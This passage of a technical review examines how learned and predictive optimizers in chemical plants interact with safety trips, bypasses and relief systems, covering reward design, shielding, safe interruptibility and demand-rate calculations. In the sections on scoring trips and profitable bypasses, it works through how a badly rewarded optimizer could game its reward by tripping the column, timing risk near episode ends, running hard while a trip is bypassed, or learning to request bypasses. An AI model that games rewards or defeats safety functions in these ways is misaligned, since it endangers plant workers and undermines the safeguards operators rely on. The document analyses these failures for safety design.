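The *OperAItor* paper gives a formula for such a bumpless transfer, which sets the integral so that the output does not jump. Suppose the column's steam loop has held the control valve closed since the trip. After the reset, the loop starts from 0% and opens the valve by about 3 points a minute, which avoids the surge to 40 tonnes an hour. For loops that have reached a limit, Control Global's *The power of external-reset feedback* describes another remedy, a preset value that puts the integral near the expected load to prevent an overshoot.

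In *Need Help Understanding PID reset windup*, a question on an automation supplier's user forum, DCS Newbie describes a pump drive whose speed controller wound up when the pump stopped. The chosen fix was to force the speed command to zero whenever the pump is not running. This passes the information up to the flow loop by putting it into initialization manual, a mode that shows the equipment below can't respond. An operator then returns both loops to their normal modes by hand.

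The same chain could extend from the flow loop to the optimizer. On the invented column, however, the chain doesn't start by itself, because the trip leaves the control valve working and nothing below the steam loop reports a fault. The steam loop will go to manual only if an engineer has connected it to the "tripped" bit or the block valve's position switch.

Even with that connection in place, only some of the consequences disappear:

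| Consequence | What the forced manual mode removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Windup | The surge from the steam loop | Windup in other affected loops that have no link to the trip |
| Raised steam target | Its effect while the loop is in manual | The stored target, if the loop takes it up again after the restart |
| Load on connected units | Nothing | Changes to the feed and to neighbouring columns |
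| False residuals | Nothing | The bias, if model updates continue |
| Interference with the operator | Changes to the steam valve | Changes to every other target the optimizer can write |

The stored target is the easiest of these to overlook. Bumpless transfer makes the switch smooth but doesn't correct a wrong target. With a stored target of 32 tonnes an hour, the steam valve starts from zero, as it should, but then opens by about 4.5 points a minute instead of 3 and settles at 80% instead of 50%.

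Some optimizers read the mode of each loop and stop using any loop that has gone to manual. This removes the stored target if the optimizer starts again from the measured flow. Further configuration determines whether the optimizer also suspends model updates and avoids changing the feed. The plant needs a defined handover, called shedding, that covers more than the tripped valve.

### Controllers designed to work with safety systems

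The most direct research on this question comes from Christofides's group. In *Process Operational Safety and Cybersecurity* (2021), Wu and Christofides describe industrial control and safety systems as fully independent layers that do not cooperate. They argue that predictive controllers should account for the safety system's actions.

*Accounting for Safety System Activation within Economic Model Predictive Control* (Albalawi, Wu and colleagues, 2017) explains why, using the same arrangement as the invented column, a safety valve in series with a control valve. When the safety valve closes, the process responds differently and the controller may lose one of its inputs. A controller that keeps using the old model may choose actions that are worse for both profit and safety. Earlier designs, including the group's own, assumed that the model stays the same throughout the prediction.

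In the new design, the controller contains the conditions under which the shutdown system and relief valves act. If its forecast reaches one of these conditions, it uses a different process model from that point on, so it can predict a trip without a status signal. The weakness is that the controller can predict an activation that never happens or fail to predict one that does, and the researchers planned to study both cases. On the column, the controller would not predict a spurious trip. A bypass would be more dangerous, because the controller would forecast a steam cut-off at 3.75 bar even though the cut-off had been bypassed.

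Including the trip in the model could also lead an economic controller to select a plan with a trip in it, if that plan is worth more than a cautious one without a trip. The 2017 design addresses this with extra constraints that take effect as the forecast approaches the activation levels and push the controller towards actions that avoid them.

In the reactor case, *On integration of feedback control and safety systems* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) simulates a predictive controller on a stirred tank in which methyl isocyanate, the chemical released in the Bhopal disaster of 1984, reacts with water. The reaction gives off heat and can become a thermal runaway, in which the hotter mixture reacts faster and heats itself further. The paper applies feed disturbances large enough to cause a runaway and activate the safety system. It then gives the controller a specific action to take when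 the safety system activates, so the controller does have the information that the safety system is acting.

The book version of the reactor study divides combinations of concentration and temperature into stable, unsafe operating and runaway regions. It tests the controller under a small disturbance and a large one, and then together with the safety system, with the aim of avoiding runaway through coordinated action. The 2018 abstract reports no comparison with a controller that lacked the activation signal, so the study is better evidence that such a design can be built than of how much the signal helps.

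The second case in the same study, a high-pressure flash drum that separates a hot feed into vapour and liquid, gives a clearer comparison. An open relief valve changes how the drum's temperature responds to heating, so Zhang and colleagues used one set of tuning parameters for a proportional-integral controller when the safety system was on and another when it was off. This gave better control than keeping the same tuning throughout, and the benefit came from adding a single on/off signal to a simple loop with no forecast or economic objective.

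The group extended the idea to connected units in *On Integration of Feedback Control and Safety Systems for Networked Chemical Processes* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2018). In the paper's example, a reactor feeds a flash drum, and several predictive controllers jointly control the process. The controllers switch models when they predict that the safety system will activate, and the researchers use the example to show that such controllers can manage the process while the safety system is active. The study also tests controllers that ignore the activation, under disturbances and equipment failures, but the abstract gives no figures for the difference between the two kinds of controller.

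The flash drum in Garcia's thesis provides a useful counterexample, because its controller did well without a separate model for the open relief valve. The drum normally runs at 10 bar, the relief valve opens at 10.5 bar, and the drum can withstand 12 bar. The controller sets the heating and uses an index of temperature and pressure to detect unsafe conditions. At normal temperature, the index reaches its threshold at about 10.45 bar. Garcia partly closed the vapour outlet, which had been 50% open:

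| Outlet closed to | Controller's response | Relief valve |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | Reduces the heating, and the index stays below its threshold | Stays shut |
| 35% | Cuts the heating to zero, and the index exceeds its threshold for a few seconds | Stays shut |
| 10% | Cuts the heating to zero | Opens, and the pressure falls |

In the last case, the relief valve closed again and the controller returned the drum to its normal state. The controller's single linear model did not lead to a bad outcome because the correct response to high pressure, reducing heat, was also the safe one. After a steam trip on the column, however, pressure and production are low, which on a running column would be a reason to add steam. An optimizer without trip status is therefore most misleading after the safety function has succeeded.

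A relief valve also closes by itself, at 9 bar in Garcia's drum, whereas the column's trip stays latched until someone resets it, perhaps an hour later. The raised target and the false bias build up during that hour, which the flash-drum results do not cover. All of these studies are simulations, and their controllers use models that engineers chose, so they provide only indirect evidence about an optimizer with a trained decision rule.

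*Operational Safety of Chemical Processes via Safe Model Predictive Control*, by Albalawi, Durand and Christofides, describes a related design from the group that sends information from safety logic to the controller without changing the independent protection. A safety logic unit uses data such as the likelihood of an equipment failure to choose a safe operating region, then sends the region's size to the predictive controller, which moves the process into that region. A plant could include trip and bypass status in this data, although the paper doesn't test this.

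### The record from real plants

No published investigation appears to attribute the harm from a process accident to an automatic controller working against a tripped safety function. Garcia's thesis cites the 2015 accident at the Exxon refinery in Torrance, California, as one that coordination between control and safety systems might have prevented, but it attributes the accident to a malfunction of the emergency system and does not describe a controller that kept working against a trip. The pump drive on the user forum is a real case of windup after a stop, but on a small scale and without an SIS.

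The absence of a known accident is some, but not strong, evidence that loop tracking, operators and the SIS itself usually contain the problem. If a column overheats after a reset and trips again, the plant's records may show only two successful trips, with no mention of the target that caused the second. The learned controller's long run at ENEOS Materials includes regular shutdowns, but operators can prepare for those, and the published accounts do not describe an unexpected trip.

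Simulation has not filled the gap either. In *OperAItor*, six of the eleven safety functions, including the high-pressure trip on the column, end the test run as soon as they act. The benchmark can therefore show whether an AI agent prevents these trips, but not what the agent would do in the hour after one.

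## What does a learned optimizer learn from trips and bypasses?

A learned optimizer's response to a trip depends on the plant records or simulations that engineers used to train it. If these leave out the state of the safety functions, the optimizer has no basis for responding to that state, even if engineers connect a status signal later. The response also depends on the reward used in training. Some common ways of scoring a trip penalize the optimizer only lightly for causing one, and a badly chosen penalty can let it get a higher reward when a safety function is bypassed.

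### Same readings, different futures

At 3.6 bar, the column's readings are the same whether its high-pressure trip is available or bypassed. If a cooling-water pump stops, a working trip cuts off the column's steam at 3.75 bar, but with the trip bypassed, the column keeps boiling until the relief valve opens. Without a status signal, the bypass is a hidden state, which affects what happens next but does not appear in the optimizer's inputs.

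A decision rule responds the same way to identical inputs, so training can only find the response that works best on average. Suppose a high steam target earns 2 units a day more than the normal one and adds one percentage point to the daily chance of a demand. Suppose also that a trip costs 100 units in lost production and a demand during a bypass costs 5,000 units on average, mostly in damage.

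| Status of the trip | Daily gain from the high steam target |
|---|---|
| Available | 2 − 0.01 × 100 = +1 |
| Bypassed | 2 − 0.01 × 5,000 = −48 |
| Hidden, and bypassed 1% of the time | 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−48) = +0.51 |

With the status hidden, the optimizer chooses the high target every day, even on days when that choice is badly wrong. If the plant bypassed the trip more than about 2% of the time, the average would turn negative and the optimizer would stop choosing the high target.

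An optimizer trained on plant history would probably not even find this average. If a column has one demand a year and its trip is bypassed 1% of the time, a demand will occur during a bypass about once a century, so the loss of 5,000 units probably won't appear in the records. Days with the trip bypassed will look slightly better than the others, because none of them ended in a trip.

A latched trip is also partly hidden, because a normal pressure reading doesn't show whether steam is available. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) studies a supervisor whose decisions depend on how the agent reached its current state. In one example, an agent on a grid isn't allowed to move right twice in a row, so whether it can move right from a given square depends on its previous move. An agent that receives only its position can't predict whether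 the move is allowed.

### What goes into the training data

Engineers often remove shutdowns from plant history before they fit a model, because the column makes no product then and the readings look like errors. Suppose a normal day earns 100 units and a high-load day 102, but in hot weather 3% of high-load days include a trip and earn only 2. The true average for high load is 0.97 × 102 + 0.03 × 2 = 99, which is less than a normal day earns. Without the shutdown days the average is 102, and high load looks better. If the engineers also cut the hours before each shutdown, the model has no examples of the column approaching the trip point and then tripping.

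Orseau and Armstrong (2016) warn in a footnote that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias. Their paper, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, is about learning machines that people must be able to stop.

Keeping the shutdown records without labels causes a different error. Suppose each tonne of steam requested warms a cold column by 4°C during a restart but has no effect while the block valve is shut. If the latched period and the restart contribute equal numbers of records, a model without trip status learns an average of 2°C per tonne requested. An optimizer that uses this model will request about twice the steam it needs when the column restarts.

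Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, found a more extreme case on real equipment. The rule-based controller that produced their historical data rarely varied its settings, so the model could predict well from the measurements alone and often ignored the actions completely. Ordinary prediction error did not reveal the problem. The team wrote tests that changed one action in a recorded situation and compared the change in the prediction with what cooling engineers expected. They then cut the input measurements from 176 to 50, which made the model respond to actions much better. A similar test for the column would switch the "tripped" bit in a recorded situation and check that the predicted effect of steam falls to zero.

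| Records | What a model may learn without a label | Useful label |
|---|---|---|
| Approach to a trip | High load has no drawback, if the engineers deleted these hours | Time and cause of the trip |
| Latched trip | Steam targets have no effect | Trip status, and the steam flow delivered as well as the target |
| Restart | A running column responds slowly | Restart phase |
| Bypass | High pressure has no consequence | Which function, with start and end times |
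| Test or calibration | Pressure can jump without a cause | Test status |

Someone may have to add the bypass times by hand from paper permits.

Even well-labelled data contains few approaches to a trip. Recent work on learned safety controls for robots gives rare dangerous cases extra weight. *FAITH* (2026) keeps earlier unsafe and near-boundary records in its training memory, so that the safety part of the system keeps learning from them as the robot's behaviour improves. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately over-represents failures. When the researchers removed this adjustment in a standard task, balancing a pole on a cart, failures became more common. A column can't supply many such examples, so most would have to come from a simulator that stays accurate above 3.75 bar.

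### Four ways to score a trip

Many simulators end the episode, or training run, when a trip occurs. The agent then loses the reward it would have collected in the rest of the run, which can be very different from the trip's cost on the plant. The table assumes 30-day runs and a real cost of 100 units per trip.

| Reward | Trip with 28 days left | Trip with six hours left |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result on the plant | −100 | −100 |
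| +100 a day for product, and the run ends | −2,800 | −25 |
| −50 a day for steam, and the run ends | +1,400 | +12.5 |

The production reward penalizes trips far too heavily early in the run and too lightly at the end. In hot weather, a high target during the last six hours gains an extra 0.5 units but raises the chance of a trip by about 0.75 percentage points. On the plant, that added risk carries an expected loss of 0.75 units, which outweighs the gain. In training, the expected loss is less than 0.2 units, so an agent that receives the time as an input learns to set its highest targets just before the run ends.

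With the steam-cost reward, the agent earns the most by tripping the column immediately. The cooling trials used a similar reward, the negative of the plant's energy use, but avoided this problem because they ran on operating plants, used a fixed 15-minute forecast, and kept the comfort limits separate from the reward. In a simulator, the usual remedy would be to continue the run through the latched period and the restart. Benchmarks that stop at a trip don't do this.

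A second option is a fixed penalty for each trip, but somebody has to choose its size. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get specific penalty values for their limits. A trip penalty also penalizes the optimizer for spurious trips it did not cause, and it has no effect on training if the penalized event never happens. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) describes a group of simulated robots whose reward deducts 30 points for hitting an obstacle or another robot. During training, a safety filter corrected every dangerous command before the robot carried it out, so no robot ever lost those points.

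Designers can instead attach a cost to the process condition. Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, did this for a simulated 320-megawatt nuclear plant, where a learned agent works above three ordinary control loops. At each step, the constraint cost C is 1 if a temperature is beyond its limit and 0 otherwise. Training maximizes

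reward − λ × C

and adjusts the multiplier λ slowly, raising the charge when violations are too frequent. No trip has to occur for the agent to incur the cost. Sun and colleagues report smaller and less frequent violations than with the methods they compared, though their approach encourages the agent to respect the limits without guaranteeing it. They also include the limits among the agent's inputs. An optimizer built this way could follow a tighter pressure limit during a bypass, provided that the limit also varied in training.

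The last option treats a trip as a replaced action. For example, the optimizer requests 20 tonnes an hour of steam and the SIS delivers none. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2017) describes two ways to score the request. The designer can penalize it or give it the reward that the replacement earned. In the second case, unsafe requests can become part of the best policy, because a safe action always replaces them.

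After a trip, requests for 20 and 32 tonnes both deliver zero steam and earn the same reward, so training does not favour the lower one. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction, which often worked better than a constant penalty or none in earlier studies they review. On the column, the penalty would be 32 for the higher request and 20 for the lower one, which pushes the target towards zero. But if the target stays at zero, so does the steam flow, even after the reset, so the optimizer still needs a status bit to detect that steam is available again.

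### When a bypass becomes profitable

Suppose the column's engineers add a penalty of 150 units per trip, on top of the 100 units of lost production. They also connect the bypass bit and include it in training. The reward still omits the damage from a demand that occurs during a bypass, because neither the records nor the simulator contains an example. The table shows the daily gain from the high steam target under different penalties, using the original one-point increase in the chance of a demand.

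| What the reward charges for | Trip available | Trip bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| Lost production only | +1 | +2 |
| Lost production, plus 150 for each trip | −0.5 | +2 |
| Lost production, plus 150 for each crossing of 3.75 bar | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Lost production, plus 250 for each crossing of 3.75 bar | −1.5 | −0.5 |

With the trip penalty, the optimizer runs at normal load while the trip works and at high load while it is bypassed. No trip can happen during a bypass, so the optimizer incurs no penalty and loses no production. Without the bypass bit, its average gain from the high target would be 0.99 × (−0.5) + 0.01 × 2 = −0.475, and it would stay at normal load every day, so the extra information makes this optimizer more dangerous.

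This is a serious objection to simply giving an optimizer a bypass bit. But hiding the bit works here only because the trip penalty is large enough to rule out the high target on ordinary days. If the penalty covered only lost production, an optimizer without the bit would choose the high target every day, bypassed or not.

Penalizing the pressure itself is better, but the penalty has to exceed 200 units per crossing in this example. At 150 units, the high target still gives a net gain during a bypass because the column doesn't shut down and lose production. The required penalty would change with the price of the product.

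A limit that the optimizer cannot trade against production avoids this calculation. The optimizer should therefore receive, along with the bypass bit, limits on pressure and steam that hold whether or not the trip can act. Luo and colleagues used two kinds of limit that could apply here. Their system considered only actions within the permitted settings, so it could guarantee those limits. It also discarded actions that its model predicted would push a measurement too far, with an allowance for uncertainty, but these limits were only as good as the forecast. For a bypassed column, a cap on the steam target is more dependable than a limit based on a forecast, since the model has probably never trained on a demand on a bypassed trip.

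The faulty reward also gives the optimizer an incentive to seek bypasses. At its best target, the optimizer gains 2 more units a day with the trip bypassed than with it available. If it could write to the software bypass switches, and its simulator included them, it could learn by trial and error to request a bypass. The hard-wired enable key would block the request at the plant but would not remove the incentive.

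### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong wanted to prevent a learning agent from changing its behaviour to avoid, or attract, human intervention. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore yields about 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors.

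They define an agent as safely interruptible if it ends up behaving as though nobody would interrupt it again. Some learning methods already do this and others don't, depending on how they estimate the future after each step. Two standard methods use these estimates, where γ discounts later rewards:

Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

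If the best next action is worth 10 and an interruption forces one worth 0, Q-learning still updates its estimate using 10, whereas Sarsa uses 0 and learns to avoid the situation. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't, but that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption.

The proof for these two methods assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. The probability of an interruption must therefore start below 1 and approach it only gradually. A safety trip has to act every time, so the proof doesn't directly apply to it.

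The goal suits some shutdowns better than others. An optimizer should not learn to avoid conditions in which operators tend to switch it off, and a spurious trip is no reason to change how it runs the column. After a real demand, however, it should learn that its high steam target helped cause the trip. An optimizer that behaved as though no trip would ever happen again would not learn this. The training records therefore need the cause of each shutdown, which plants often establish only after an investigation.

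Orseau and Armstrong left scheduled interruptions for later work. An agent that knows when it will lose control should prepare so that the interruption does little harm. For a planned test of the column's trip, for example, the optimizer could reduce load before the technician places the bypass.

### Shielding and the missing shield

A shield is software that checks each action of a learning agent and replaces any that could lead to breaking a safety rule. Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield in advance from the rules and a simplified model of the process. One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Its inlet valve lets in up to two litres a second and must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since the tank could otherwise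 overflow before the valve may close again. In simulation, the learning methods found the best policy with and without the shield, but much sooner with it.

Unlike the column's trip, this shield acts early and blocks only dangerous actions.

The learning guarantees require that the agent can determine the shield's state, either directly or from the process measurements, and that the rule for replacing actions stays constant over time. Pressure measurements don't show whether a trip is latched. A bypass changes the replacement rule, and the agent can't account for the change unless it receives the bypass status. Alshiekh and colleagues also say that a shield that replaces the agent's actions must stay active after training, because the learned policy may still choose unsafe actions.

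Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result under similar conditions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* shows that training behind a safety filter need not reduce final performance at all. The filter must block every action that could lead to failure and no others, must not change over time, and must be the same in training and in use. A trip breaks the first condition because, while latched, it also blocks harmless amounts of steam. A bypass breaks it too, because nothing then blocks the dangerous actions. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), in which robots learn to avoid unnecessary corrections, likewise treats using the same filter throughout as critical to its method.

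Gadipudi and colleagues tested the effect of removing the filter, so their study is the closest available experiment to a bypassed trip. In the hardest setting, three simulated robots crossed an arena with four obstacles.

| Training method | Episodes with a collision, filter off | Robots that reached their goals |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method behind the filter | 98.3% | 100% |
| Learning only from the corrected actions | 8.0% | 99.9% |
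| Corrected actions, plus the filter's answers in invented near-collisions | 0% | 93.4% |

The standard method did so badly because the filter had hidden the consequences of dangerous commands and kept near-collisions out of the data. With 16 robots, both methods that lacked the invented near-collisions led to a collision in every episode. An earlier method that penalizes the filter's corrections still had collisions in 44% of episodes with three robots, and only about 11% of the robots reached their goals.

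These percentages don't predict how an optimizer would behave on a distillation column. The filter checked commands 20 times a second and its corrections hardly hindered the robots, whereas a trip may act once a year and stops production, so an optimizer has less opportunity and less reason to depend on it. But the data has a similar gap, because as long as the column's trip works, the history contains almost nothing above 3.75 bar. Engineers could fill this gap as Gadipudi and colleagues did, by simulating high pressures with the trip off and training the optimizer on the steam cuts they would want at those pressures.

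### Unavailable equipment in the cooling trials

Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment supplier Trane, ran their system on the chiller plants of a university campus and a mixed-use building. Over three months at each site, it used about 9% and 13% less energy than Trane's rule-based controller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes this as evidence from two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

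Every five minutes the system chose up to 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. Its inputs included whether equipment was on or off. On/off status is useful but incomplete, because "off" can mean that a chiller has tripped, is under repair or is not needed. The controller can restart the chiller only in the last case. The paper does not describe how the system handled a chiller that had tripped or was out of service.

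It does describe several related arrangements:

- The building management system checked each action and could change it before passing it on. The researchers treated these changes as part of the plant's behaviour, so different requests could have the same result.
- In cold weather the plant could cool water without running the compressors. The learned system still produced settings for both modes, and the plant ignored those that didn't apply.
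- Hand-written rules chose how many chillers to run, partly because a chiller could not start and stop more than once every two hours.
- Control returned to the rule-based controller if the learned system broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action. An operator then had to switch the learned system back on by hand, much as someone has to reset a latched trip.

The training data may have left out what happened after the rule-based controller took over because of a broken limit. At one stage, the team trained only on data from periods when the learned system was in control. This helped the model learn the effects of its actions, but it would also have excluded the time after such a handover.

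A companion simulator comes closer to representing missing equipment. One task in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) limits the agent to some of the chillers, for instance one or two out of three. But the best policy in that task is to run a single chiller, and the task ignores water temperatures. It therefore tests whether an agent can obey a limit, but not how it responds to losing a chiller it needs.

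## How does running closer to a trip point change the demand rate?

Running closer to a trip point can raise the demand rate much faster than it shrinks the margin. If the column's average pressure rises from 3.00 to 3.15 bar, the margin to the high-pressure trip falls by a fifth, but expected demands can rise from about one in 30 years to nearly three a year. A pressure rise of about 0.15 bar is enough to produce the increase assumed in the training example above, where a high steam target adds one percentage point to the daily chance of a demand, or between three and four demands a year.

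### Why optimizers move towards limits

If one more tonne of steam earns money, and prices and process behaviour stay constant, each further tonne earns the same amount, so profit rises until the plant reaches a limit. Control Engineering's *Profitable Process Control* states that the best operating point for a linear optimizer always lies where two or more limits meet. In its reactor example, the optimizer lowers the product's purity to half a percentage point above specification, then raises production until it reaches a limit on the feed. Profit rises from about $90 to $169 a minute. An optimizer can settle away from the limits when prices or process behaviour vary, for instance if the product's price falls once output exceeds demand.

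Engineers normally set an optimizer's limits inside the trip point. The margin depends on how much the process varies, measured by the standard deviation, σ. Control Global's *Justify improved control via process economics* (2025) describes a distillation column whose pressure should not exceed 37.5 on the article's scale. The setpoint is 35.5, about three standard deviations lower, and the pressure sometimes drops to 33.5. Tighter control allows a higher setpoint and raises the lowest pressure to about 36. A column floods less easily at higher pressure, so this one can then carry about 25% more vapour.

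Muske and Finegan, in *Analysis of a Class of Statistical Techniques for Estimating the Economic Benefit*, give a common rule for how far the average can move:

move = (1 − new σ / old σ) × old margin

Halving σ therefore lets the average move halfway to the limit. Muske and Finegan also measured a real ethanol column whose product had to contain at least 74% ethanol. Under the old control, which relied on manual adjustments, the average was 79.82% with a standard deviation of 2.495. Automatic control cut the standard deviation to 0.263, and the average moved to 74.54%. The share of readings below the limit barely changed, from 4.2% to 4.3%, so the plant had used the whole improvement to run closer to the limit.

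A product specification can tolerate readings outside its limit 4% of the time, but a safety system trips the first time a reading crosses the trip point. This difference also matters for learned controllers, such as the neural network that *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) trains to keep a simulated process within its limits with 99% probability. If a plant ran one such process a day and the limit were a trip point, the remaining 1% would mean three to four trips a year.

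### Counting the crossings

In the 1940s Stephen Rice, an engineer who studied electrical noise, derived a formula for how often a randomly varying signal crosses a given level. For a margin d, measured from the average pressure to the trip point, it gives

demands per year = N₀ × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where N₀ is the number of times a year the pressure crosses its own average on the way up. *Counting of level crossings for inertial random processes* (2023) sets out the assumptions of the original version. The pressure follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution that doesn't change over time, and how fast the pressure is moving at any moment doesn't depend on its value. The paper counts crossings in both directions, so its result is twice the number of upward ones.

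The exponential term is the height of the bell curve at the trip point divided by its height at the average. The pressure crosses both levels at the same typical speed, so the numbers of crossings have the same ratio as the heights.

Suppose the column's pressure rises through its average once an hour, or 8,760 times a year, and σ is 0.15 bar. The normal margin of 0.75 bar is then 5σ. If the optimizer increases the steam flow on a hot afternoon, the cooling-water valve can open fully, and the pressure then settles above 3 bar.

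| Average pressure | Margin | Alarms a year (3.5 bar) | Demands a year (3.75 bar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.000 bar | 5σ | 34 | 0.033 |
| 3.075 bar | 4.5σ | 158 | 0.35 |
| 3.150 bar | 4σ | 576 | 2.9 |
| 3.300 bar | 3σ | 3,600 | 97 |

Moving the first 0.15 bar closer to the trip point multiplies the demand rate by 90. At 4σ, the pressure exceeds the trip point for only about 17 minutes a year, so an optimizer could meet a 99.99% compliance target and still cause nearly three trips a year. These figures don't account for the operator, who will stop some excursions after the alarm, though this one measurement would produce 576 alarms a year, or more than one and a half a day.

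### How good is the Gaussian assumption?

Data from Muske and Finegan's column allow a rough check of the Gaussian assumption. The average was 2.3σ from the limit before the improvement and 2.1σ after it. A Gaussian distribution would put about 1% and 2% of the readings beyond the limit, respectively, but a little over 4% were beyond it in both periods. The old data had two peaks, and the new data had a longer tail on the side near the limit. The recordings lasted only four hours and an hour and a half, with a reading every two minutes, so these percentages represent about five readings in the first period and two in the second. That is enough to cast doubt on the Gaussian shape at 2σ, but recordings this short cannot test it at 5σ.

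Control Engineering puts the point more strongly, calling real variations "never normal". It also says control tends to get worse near a limit because the process may react more strongly there and the controller may have less room to act. The column has the second problem. Once the cooling-water valve is fully open, the pressure loop can't correct a further rise, so σ is likely to grow as the margin shrinks. If σ goes up by 10% while the average rises to 3.15 bar, the formula gives about 12 demands a year instead of 2.9.

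A short period of high variability can also cause most of the year's demands. Suppose σ doubles to 0.30 bar for 1% of the year, perhaps during storms that disturb the cooling water. This barely changes σ for the whole year, from 0.150 to 0.152 bar, but the column has 3.9 demands a year at its normal margin instead of 0.033. Raising the average pressure to 3.15 bar increases the demand rate to about 15 a year. The demand rate is far higher than the simple formula predicts, but reducing the margin multiplies it by four instead of 90.

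Rice's formula is therefore a poor way to predict a plant's demand rate from its standard deviation. It is more useful for showing that the rate depends on the margin measured in standard deviations, and that a small error in the margin or the standard deviation can change the predicted rate severalfold.

### Sudden failures

An optimizer that smooths the feed and steam might halve σ to 0.075 bar. The average pressure could then rise to 3.375 bar under Muske and Finegan's rule. The margin is still 5σ, so Rice's formula still gives 0.033 demands a year if the pressure crosses its average as often as before.

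When a cooling-water pump stops, however, the pressure rises steadily, and σ has little to do with how soon it reaches the trip point. At 0.05 bar a minute, the column takes 15 minutes to go from 3.00 to 3.75 bar, but only 7.5 minutes from 3.375 bar. Suppose the pump stops twice a year, and a standby pump or the operator restores control after three minutes on average, with recovery times that follow an exponential distribution. Then

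demands from pump failures = 2 × exp(−time available / 3 minutes)

This gives 0.013 demands a year at the old pressure and 0.16 at the new one. With the 0.033 from ordinary variation included, the total more than quadruples, from 0.046 to 0.20 a year, even though the pressure is steadier.

*Operational Limits*, a guide from the automation supplier Emerson, treats the band between the alarm and the trip as time for the operator to respond. On the column that band is 0.25 bar, or five minutes at this rate of rise. At an average of 3.375 bar, ordinary variation would set off the alarm about six times a day. To get back to 34 alarms a year, engineers would have to raise the alarm to 3.625 bar, but that would cut the operator's time to two and a half minutes, and Emerson warns against this kind of reduction.

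*Rice Formula for processes with jumps and applications* (Dalmao and Mordecki, 2012) extends the formula to signals that combine smooth variation with sudden jumps. At very high levels, smooth crossings dominate in some of the paper's examples and jump crossings in others, so an engineer cannot assume that either kind is negligible. In the pump example, failures cause about 30% of the demands before the change and over 80% after it. An optimizer that estimates its margin from ordinary days would miss most of the increase.

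### From demands to hazardous events

IEC 61511 divides safety functions by how often demands occur. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025), from the Norwegian university NTNU and the research institute SINTEF, gives the definitions. A function is in *low-demand mode* if demands come no more than once a year and in *high-demand mode* if they come more often. In *continuous mode*, the function keeps the process safe as part of normal operation. At 4σ, the column's trip is therefore in high-demand mode.

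In low-demand mode, the usual calculation is

hazard rate = demand rate × PFD

A trip with a dangerous failure rate λ of 0.01 a year and a test interval T of one year has a PFD of λT/2, or 0.005. Multiplying this by a demand rate of 0.033 a year gives a hazard rate of 0.00016 a year, or about one unmet demand in 6,000 years. At 2.9 demands a year, the same calculation gives 0.015 a year, which is impossible because the trip fails only 0.01 times a year and each failure can lead to at most one hazardous event before someone finds and repairs it.

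King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, gives a formula that avoids this error for a function with a single channel, where D is the demand rate:

hazard rate = λ × (1 − exp(−DT / 2))

A failure stays hidden for T/2 on average before the next test, and the term in brackets is the chance that at least one demand arrives in that time. The formula reduces to demand rate × PFD when demands are rare, and the hazard rate levels off at λ as they become frequent.

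For the column, the formula gives 0.00016 hazardous events a year at 5σ and 0.0077, or about one in 130 years, at 4σ. The hazard rate is almost 50 times higher at 4σ with the same SIS. The formula is still approximate, because it treats every failure as if it happened halfway between tests. Averaging over all possible failure times gives about 0.0068 at 4σ, which doesn't change the conclusion.

Frequent demands also reduce the value of testing. In low-demand mode, a yearly test will probably find a failed valve before the next demand. Kenexis' *Beyond PFD* explains that in high-demand mode the demand will probably come first, so engineers can no longer take credit for the test and must prevent the failure or add redundant equipment. IEC 61511 allows a level 2 function to have a single valve in low-demand mode, but requires it to keep working after one hardware fault in high-demand mode. If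 the column's trip had to meet level 2, its single block valve would no longer be enough once an optimizer pushed the trip past one demand a year.

Lundteigen and colleagues work through how demand affects the required PFD for a flare drum, a vessel that collects gas on its way to the flare. The outlet stays shut until the pressure reaches a set level, when the safety function should open a valve. If it doesn't, a mechanical pressure element should open at a slightly higher pressure. The tolerable frequency of both failing to open is once in 10,000 years.

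| Demands a year | Required PFD | Safety integrity level | Tests a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 2 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 2 | 18 |
| 20 | 0.0005 | 3 | 36 |

The drum has two to five demands a year, and the higher rates are illustrations. At 20 a year, the plant would have to test the function every ten days, which the paper describes as unrealistic, partly because the tests would wear out the equipment. Lundteigen and colleagues suggest counting successful responses to real demands as tests.

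The result also depends on the choice of measure. In high-demand mode the standard allows either the PFD or the frequency of dangerous failures, without guidance on which to use. The required failure frequency doesn't depend on the demand rate. King prefers the failure frequency and applies it to another flare drum, where experienced operators expected about 22 demands a year. The function would have needed level 2 based on the PFD, but only level 1 based on the failure frequency.

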